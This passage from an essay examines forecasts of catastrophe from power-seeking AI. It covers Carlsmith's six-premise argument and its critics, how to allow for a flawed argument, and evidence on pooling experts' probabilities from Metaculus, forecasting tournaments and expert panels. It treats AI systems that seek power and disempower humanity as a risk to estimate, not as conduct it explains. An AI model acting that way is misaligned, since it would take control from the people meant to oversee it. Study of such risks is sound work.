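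Eli Lifland, whose overall estimate was 30%, made a related criticism in his review. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers it, much as players of strategy board games think about win conditions, positions from which they would feel confident of winning. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead people to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%. In that case, very high premise probabilities may be correct, but people hesitate to give them.

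Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important and that his report could have said more about it. But he thought the question of how humanity reaches a good future was too broad, because the answer also depends on misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that his framing would make the project harder. The MTAIR team, which built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, points out that humanity got through earlier dangers without reaching complete safety, so requiring it may rule out muddling through.

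### The defence of splitting an argument up

Some conclusions require many things to happen. Carlsmith's reply to Soares gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to estimate the probability of that claim is to split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he adds that leaving a claim whole can make it hard to see how many conditions it contains.

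Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in choosing premises that match the real structure of the problem. A factor that makes several premises likely together should be a premise itself. For Trump, that factor might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests a sudden jump in capabilities or general incompetence in how governments and companies respond. He also thinks any version of the argument needs at least three separate claims, namely that very capable AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem and that people fail to solve it.

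A list of required steps also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step. Soares and Carlsmith discussed several, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident, building one out of scientific curiosity, or mishandling an easy alignment problem. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up close to half the risk. If he is right, including them would raise his 5% estimate to about 10% at most, still far below Soares's 77%.

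Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method for forecasting in general. Going through the steps makes you think about each one and protects against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. Yudkowsky's other example of the method failing was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman says that he wanted the answer to be yes and that, before building the model, he had set the probability at which he would sign up. Nobody yet knows whether his estimate was wrong, and two examples picked by a critic can't show how often the method fails.

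Good Judgment had the multiple stage fallacy in mind when it asked the superforecasters to compare their direct estimates with the products of their premise probabilities. In the first round, the median direct estimate was about twice the median product. Soares would expect a gap in that direction, but it is small compared with the disagreement between him and the superforecasters.

The check can identify forecasters whose probabilities multiply to a number they don't believe, but it can't reveal missing routes to catastrophe, because the question covered only worlds in which all six premises are true. A forecaster who thinks mainly about how a catastrophe could fail to happen may also do so when making her direct estimate. A better test would give half the panel a list of requirements for survival instead. If the two halves implied very different risks, the organisers would know that much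 of the answer came from the wording, but not which half was closer to the truth.

### A formula for arguments that may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

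P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Even an argument that looks solid might have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

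Multiplying the superforecasters' final medians for the six premises gives an AI risk of 0.2%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behind this figure is wrong, in which case the risk is 20% (the fallback figure).

| How to combine 0.2% (weight 90%) and 20% (weight 10%) | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 2.2% |
| Average of log-odds | 0.32% |
| Weighted median | 0.2% |

The average is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.18%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the case where the model is wrong. The weighted median would stay at 0.2% even if the fallback figure were 100%, because 90% of the weight is on the 0.2% estimate.

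Averaging the probabilities is right here because the model is either sound or not, so the law of total probability applies again. The case also falls under Sevilla's exception for mutually exclusive assumptions. Anyone who accepts the 10% and the 20% should therefore accept 2.2%, whichever rule they use to combine experts.

The formula can also lower an estimate. With the same 10% chance of a faulty model and the same 20% fallback, Soares's 77% would fall to 71%, and Carlsmith's 5% would rise only to 6.5%. Doubt about the model matters most for very low estimates, because almost any fallback is many times higher.

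Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is the clearest case. If his reasoning has even a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk is at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a risk estimate for particle colliders. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black hole disaster, but the chance of an error in the physics must be far greater than that.

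### Where the two numbers could come from

The result depends heavily on both the chance of a flaw and the fallback figure. With a model that says 0.2%, the possibilities include these:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 0.68% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.44% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues look at how often published science goes wrong. One statistical analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because many never lead to a retraction. Errors are common even in simple arithmetic with lives at stake. For example, hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

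Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts, which are easier to judge separately:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight.

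The third part, the calculation, hardly matters for AI because multiplying six probabilities is easy. The doubts are about the theory, including whether very capable systems will tend to seek power, and the model, including whether six steps in a row describe the danger well. If you were 95% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the model, the chance of a flaw in at least one of them would be about 15%. Nobody has measured the error rate of arguments about unprecedented technology, but they seem unlikely to be more reliable than biomedical papers. A figure well above 1% therefore seems reasonable, though we have no evidence for choosing between 10% and 30%.

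The fallback figure is harder to justify. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, even for colliders. It could come from a survey or a reference class, but many survey respondents have heard arguments like Carlsmith's, so their answers partly depend on the argument in doubt. The fallback must also allow for flaws that made the original estimate too high.

One way round this is to choose an acceptable level of risk and use the formula to find how low the fallback probability must be. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the fallback probability would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be so confident. In the AI example, someone who sees a 10% chance of a flaw and wants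 to keep the total below 1% must argue that the fallback probability is below 8.2%. People can debate that claim without agreeing on an exact figure.

Critics may object that both numbers are invented. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned about the launch without any large trials to draw on. It argues that risk managers regularly have to use rough, contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This doesn't make the numbers accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it gives governments no reason to act on them. But anyone who leaves out the second half of the formula and reports the plain 0.2% as the risk is also inventing something, because they have assumed that the model can't be wrong or that the risk would be the same if it were.

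Ord and colleagues also apply the criticism to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and the one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose two arguments each support a risk of 0.2%, and each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed. Both then fail only 1% of the time. If we assume a 20% risk when every argument fails, adding the second argument lowers the overall estimate from 2.2% to 0.4%. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way. They argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones could not lose their charge, and that observations of stars rule out the remaining dangerous cases. Twelve experts who assign probabilities to the same six premises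 have supplied only one argument, even if they agree closely.

### Rival models of the same risk

A different model of the same risk is a better source for the fallback figure than a guess. Bates built one in a second contest essay. He had noticed that people had tried many ways of estimating the numbers in AI risk models, but he could find only one published structure, Carlsmith's.

Bates's criticism was that Carlsmith's chain leaves out time. He compares it to a hurdles race with one runner, in which you ask only whether the runner finishes. In reality an AI catastrophe is in a race with a solution to the alignment problem and with other disasters, and only the first to finish counts. Suppose an AI catastrophe would come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and a solution in 2045, 2060 or 2075, with all dates equally likely and independent. If you compare only the middle dates, the solution comes five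 years too late, but it comes first in three of the nine possible pairs.

The survey answers Bates used had a similar pattern. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for a solution was 2060, but about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. When he kept the probability of each step fixed and drew the dates at random from the answers, the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070, fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

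Some of that fall is not reassuring, because it comes from simulated futures in which a nuclear war or a totalitarian government came first. The model also assumes that a single discovery removes the risk completely. And respondents may have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated how likely a catastrophe was, in which case the simulation counts it twice. Bates wanted to show that a change in structure can matter as much as years of work on the numbers, and a fall of about a third supports him. He doesn't claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

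The MTAIR team's interactive model lets users weight Carlsmith's chain against broader arguments, such as that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one, or that past predictions of human extinction have a poor record. A user might give the chain three times the weight of these arguments, while people at a workshop on the model preferred equal weights. If the chain gave 2% and the broader arguments 20%, an ordinary weighted average would be 6.5% with the three-to-one weights and 11% with equal weights. The team also proposed adding a model in which survival requires several things to go right, so that users don't have to choose between Carlsmith's framing and Soares's.

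Suppose the examples above were weighted this way, with 60% on Carlsmith's 5%, 30% on a version with time added (which would be about 3.4% if it fell by the same proportion as Bates's figure), and 10% on the 77.5% from Soares's survival list. The average is 11.8%, and about two thirds of it comes from the survival list. The list's probabilities were only an illustration, and Carlsmith disputes that survival requires all three conditions, so the most useful next step would be to find out how likely survival is when one of them is missing.

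## What forecasting records show

Nobody will know for decades whether Carlsmith's premises hold, but researchers have tested the pooling rules on thousands of other questions whose answers are now known. They mostly score the rules with the Brier score and the log score, which are the quadratic and logarithmic penalties from the case for averaging log-odds. Lower is better on both, and someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

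### Geopolitics and general knowledge

The best-known evidence for averaging log-odds comes from forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). Their aggregator, which averages the log-odds and then extremizes the result using a single adjustable number, beat several widely used rules. According to Sevilla, even the plain average of log-odds did better than both the median and the average of the probabilities.

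With only 69 events, a few surprises could change the ranking. The size of the correction is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with both factors Sevilla has recommended, 1.73 and 2.5. Sevilla complains that the researchers chose their factor with hindsight, which makes the extremized version look better than it should.

An older experiment found much less difference between the rules. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, gave ten groups of four people, most of them graduate students, 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right. Each group answered 20 questions under each of five procedures, which ranged from no contact to discussion until everyone agreed. The table shows Seaver's results converted to Brier scores, with group members weighted equally.

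| | Before any exchange of views | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 0.253 | 0.230 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| Multiplied odds | 0.253 | 0.276 |

On their own, the participants did slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. Both kinds of averaging helped, and the small gap between them reversed after the groups talked. Multiplying the odds did no better than asking one person, and it did worse after discussion. This is expected, because the formula still counts each answer as separate evidence after group members have shared what they know. Discussion also made the groups' probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated.

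The two averages couldn't have differed much on Seaver's questions. In Sevilla's simulations, they typically differ by no more than three percentage points when the individual answers lie between 10% and 90%. When the answers run from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference can reach 18 points. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers are spread even more widely, so tests on moderate answers provide little evidence about which rule suits them.

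### The Metaculus comparison

After Sevilla published his recommendation, a commenter tested it on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The commenter scored each rule twice, once weighting all forecasts equally and once giving recent ones more weight.

| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
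|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The average of log-odds beat the median and the average of the probabilities in all four columns. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each rule's Brier score by at least 0.013, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the three rules. Whose forecasts were used, and how old they were, mattered more than the formula for combining them. This complicates pooling the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, some of whom answered in 2021.

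Metaculus also publishes its own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result. It scored 0.110 and 0.359 on the 722 questions for which it was available, better than anything in the table, although the commenter noted that it had done less well recently.

Mennen, who favours averaging probabilities, suspected that averaging log-odds did better in these results because it usually gives a more extreme answer, which improves scores whenever forecasters are underconfident, even if the method has no other merit. A fairer test would extremize both averages, each by the factor that works best for it. Sevilla ran this test on 899 Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Without extremizing, the average of log-odds was better by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.022 on the log score. With extremizing, its lead fell to 0.001 and 0.005,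 so most of its advantage came from being more extreme.

Extremizing may also look good only because the factor was chosen to fit past forecasts. A factor of 2.5 made the log score worse, but when Sevilla tried 1.5, extremizing scored best. The commenter replied that you can always find a factor that improves past forecasts unless those forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus's own measure of its forecasters' underconfidence had fallen from 22% before 2020 to 4% since then, which left little for extremizing to correct.

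Sevilla thought a community's confidence would change slowly, and gave about a 70% chance that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would help on the next 100. The commenter tested that procedure on the latest 200 or so questions in the historical data, found it only marginally better than the median and the plain average of log-odds, and offered to bet against Sevilla at those odds. The commenter's case seems stronger, at least for a site where forecasters can see the crowd's current estimate and correct their habits.

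The starting point for extremizing mattered too. Using a factor close to 1.73, Sevilla got a log score of 0.351 when he pushed the forecasts away from 50%, and 0.340 when he pushed them away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes". That share can't be known in advance. Forecasters can estimate it from past results on a site with hundreds of similar questions, but they can't do this for AI catastrophe.

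### Why combining forecasts helps

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses four years of tournament forecasts to examine why some aggregation rules beat others. Its statistical model separates inaccuracy into random error (noise), systematic error (bias) and missing information. One of the rules tested averages probits, which stretch the ends of the probability scale much as log-odds do.

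For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging the probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by removing noise. It also worsened the score by about 0.02, mainly through the pull towards 50% that Baron and colleagues describe. The median reduced this problem, and averaging probits nearly eliminated it. Satopää and colleagues therefore recommend averaging probits if the aim is to remove noise.

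None of these rules can add together the separate information that different people hold. A more complicated Bayesian aggregator, designed to distinguish noise from private information, did best overall. It lost its lead when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team. Team members had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, and the aggregator wrongly treated some of it as private information.

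Forecasters also had less private information to add when the event was further away. Close to the deadline, news comes out that some people notice and others miss. At the longer end of the range, about 60 days ahead, the Bayesian aggregator helped more by correcting bias. If that pattern held for decades, separate evidence among experts would be little reason to extremize forecasts for 2070. But a trend over two months is weak evidence about what happens over half a century.

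Other comparisons have had conflicting results, so the best rule evidently depends on the crowd. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected individual judgements for miscalibration and then averaged them in log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. But *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that, in its data, the ordinary average of probabilities beat the geometric mean and a family of averages based on odds.

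### Larger tests since 2024

Recent studies cover more questions, and several combine forecasts from language models. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, scored forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions at early, middle and late stages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts from one AI system on each of 1,610 questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) combined forecasts from three leading language models.

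| Brier score | Average of probabilities | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassoun and colleagues, people | 0.147 | 0.143 | not tested |
| *AIA Forecaster*, one AI system | 0.1140 | 0.1138 | not tested |
| *ForecastBench*, three AI models | not reported | 0.197 | 0.194 |

The margin of error in *ForecastBench* is about 0.024, eight times the gap between its two rules. The gap in *AIA Forecaster* is too small to matter. The median's lead among human forecasters looks more reliable. When Hassoun and colleagues compared the rules question by question, the average did worse than the median by several standard errors. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which pooled thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments, also found that the median generally did better.

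The benefit of pooling itself varied much more. On Metaculus, individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179, and taking the median improved it by 23%, to 0.138. For the AI system, averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved the score by less than 4%, from 0.1182 to 0.1140. The comparison isn't clean because the questions were different, but ten runs of one system probably share most of their mistakes. Adding a supervisor agent that looked into disagreements between the runs helped substantially more than averaging did.

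### Weighting experts by test questions

Another way to improve a combined forecast, besides changing the formula, is to find better experts. Roger Cooke's method, developed at Delft University of Technology, weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a median, a value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a value she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

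Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should find about one true value below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance. With N questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

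| True values below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

The expert in the last row missed eight of the 20 values, twice as many as the expert above her, but her score is about a hundred times lower. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so nobody can earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke combines the other experts' distributions in a linear pool, so his method is a version of averaging probabilities.

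If you test the weights on the same questions that produced them, the method looks better than it is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. For someone worried about a catastrophe at the edge of the distribution, the extra informativeness may not justify the poorer calibration.

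The larger problem for AI risk is finding test questions. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, which resemble the eruptions they will have to forecast. AI experts could be tested on next year's benchmark scores or the cost of training a model, but someone might estimate these very well and have no special insight into whether people could regain control of a power-seeking system. Benchmark questions test knowledge that bears mainly on Carlsmith's first premise, and the reviewers and superforecasters disagree far more about the later premises.

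### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing the people who make these forecasts. Between June and October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

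Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. Long-range questions used reciprocal scoring. The main results were median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI (AI specialists in the right-hand column) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (AI specialists in the right-hand column) | 2.1% | 12% |

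"Extinction" included a fall in world population to below 5,000. This is narrower than Carlsmith's outcome, since people could survive in large numbers after losing all power.

Four months of argument hardly moved either group towards the other. You would expect this if the groups had rival views of how AI will develop, so it gives some support to averaging the two groups' probabilities, though it doesn't show how much weight each group deserves.

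The institute hoped that near-term questions would help with that. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), it scored 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and participants who did well on these questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk than the rest. A funder who weighted participants by their near-term scores would therefore get roughly the same spread of long-term estimates.

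On AI, though, both groups had expected much slower progress. The institute looked at three tests of language models, MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts), and at when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual results.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
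|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, but four questions about closely related developments are weak grounds for trusting their higher estimates of AI risk. The larger set showed no link between accuracy and worry about AI risk.

### The LEAP panel

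The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a much longer record. Since 2025 it has repeatedly surveyed several hundred experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, and a group of superforecasters. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, so the institute can compare the same people's short-term accuracy with their longer-term forecasts.

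In spring 2026 the panel answered questions about AGI, which the institute defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. You can't simply halve the experts' 80% to get a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

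The institute also concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had made the same mistake, which apparently persisted despite three years of rapid progress.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress doesn't by itself imply a much higher risk of catastrophe. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 100% increases his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The superforecasters finally gave that premise 80%, and raising it to 100% leaves the product of their median probabilities below 0.3%. Faster progress would change these estimates greatly only if it also made the later premises more likely, for instance by leaving less time to work on alignment, and the benchmark scores don't establish whether it does.

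### From resolved questions to catastrophe

Long-range forecasts are rarely scored. *Long range subjective probability* is an exception. It scores forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which could not be fully resolved until 2022. The questions were about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly, so forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right. Even so, specialists beat non-specialists only on nuclear weapons, not on borders. Forecasting what happens after a new technology arrives is probably harder than forecasting either.

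The low probability of a catastrophe makes pooling rules harder still to test. Suppose one rule gives 2% to each of 50 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.2%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that outcome is 36% if the first rule is right and 90% if the second is, so it favours the lower figure by only 2.5 to one. If 2% is correct, it would take nearly 1,000 such questions for the first rule's average Brier score to beat the second's by two standard errors. The Metaculus comparison had 847 questions, and over a third of them resolved "yes".

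The existing tests also leave out the very small probabilities on which the rules disagree most. Satopää and colleagues replaced every answer of 0% with 1%, and the Metaculus comparison used a scale that ran from 1% to 99%. Four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall estimates below 1%. If those four are raised to 1%, averaging the reviewers' log-odds gives 6.1% instead of 1.3%. The good record of averaging log-odds therefore supports something closer to 6.1%, because nobody has shown that the rule works when one expert gives a probability of one in five million.

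No pooling rule can remove an error that forecasters share. Hassoun and colleagues found resolved Metaculus questions on which their method closely followed the crowd and the crowd was wrong. They attribute this to forecasters relying on the same inconclusive data.

The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how little the choice of rule can matter in such a case. Averaging the superforecasters' 2.3% and the specialists' 8.6% gives 5.5% using probabilities and 4.5% using log-odds. Extremizing the 4.5% away from 50% by Sevilla's factor of 1.73 would have lowered it to 0.5%. One surprise could be bad luck, but both groups had also given less than a 50% chance to the result on each of the three benchmarks.
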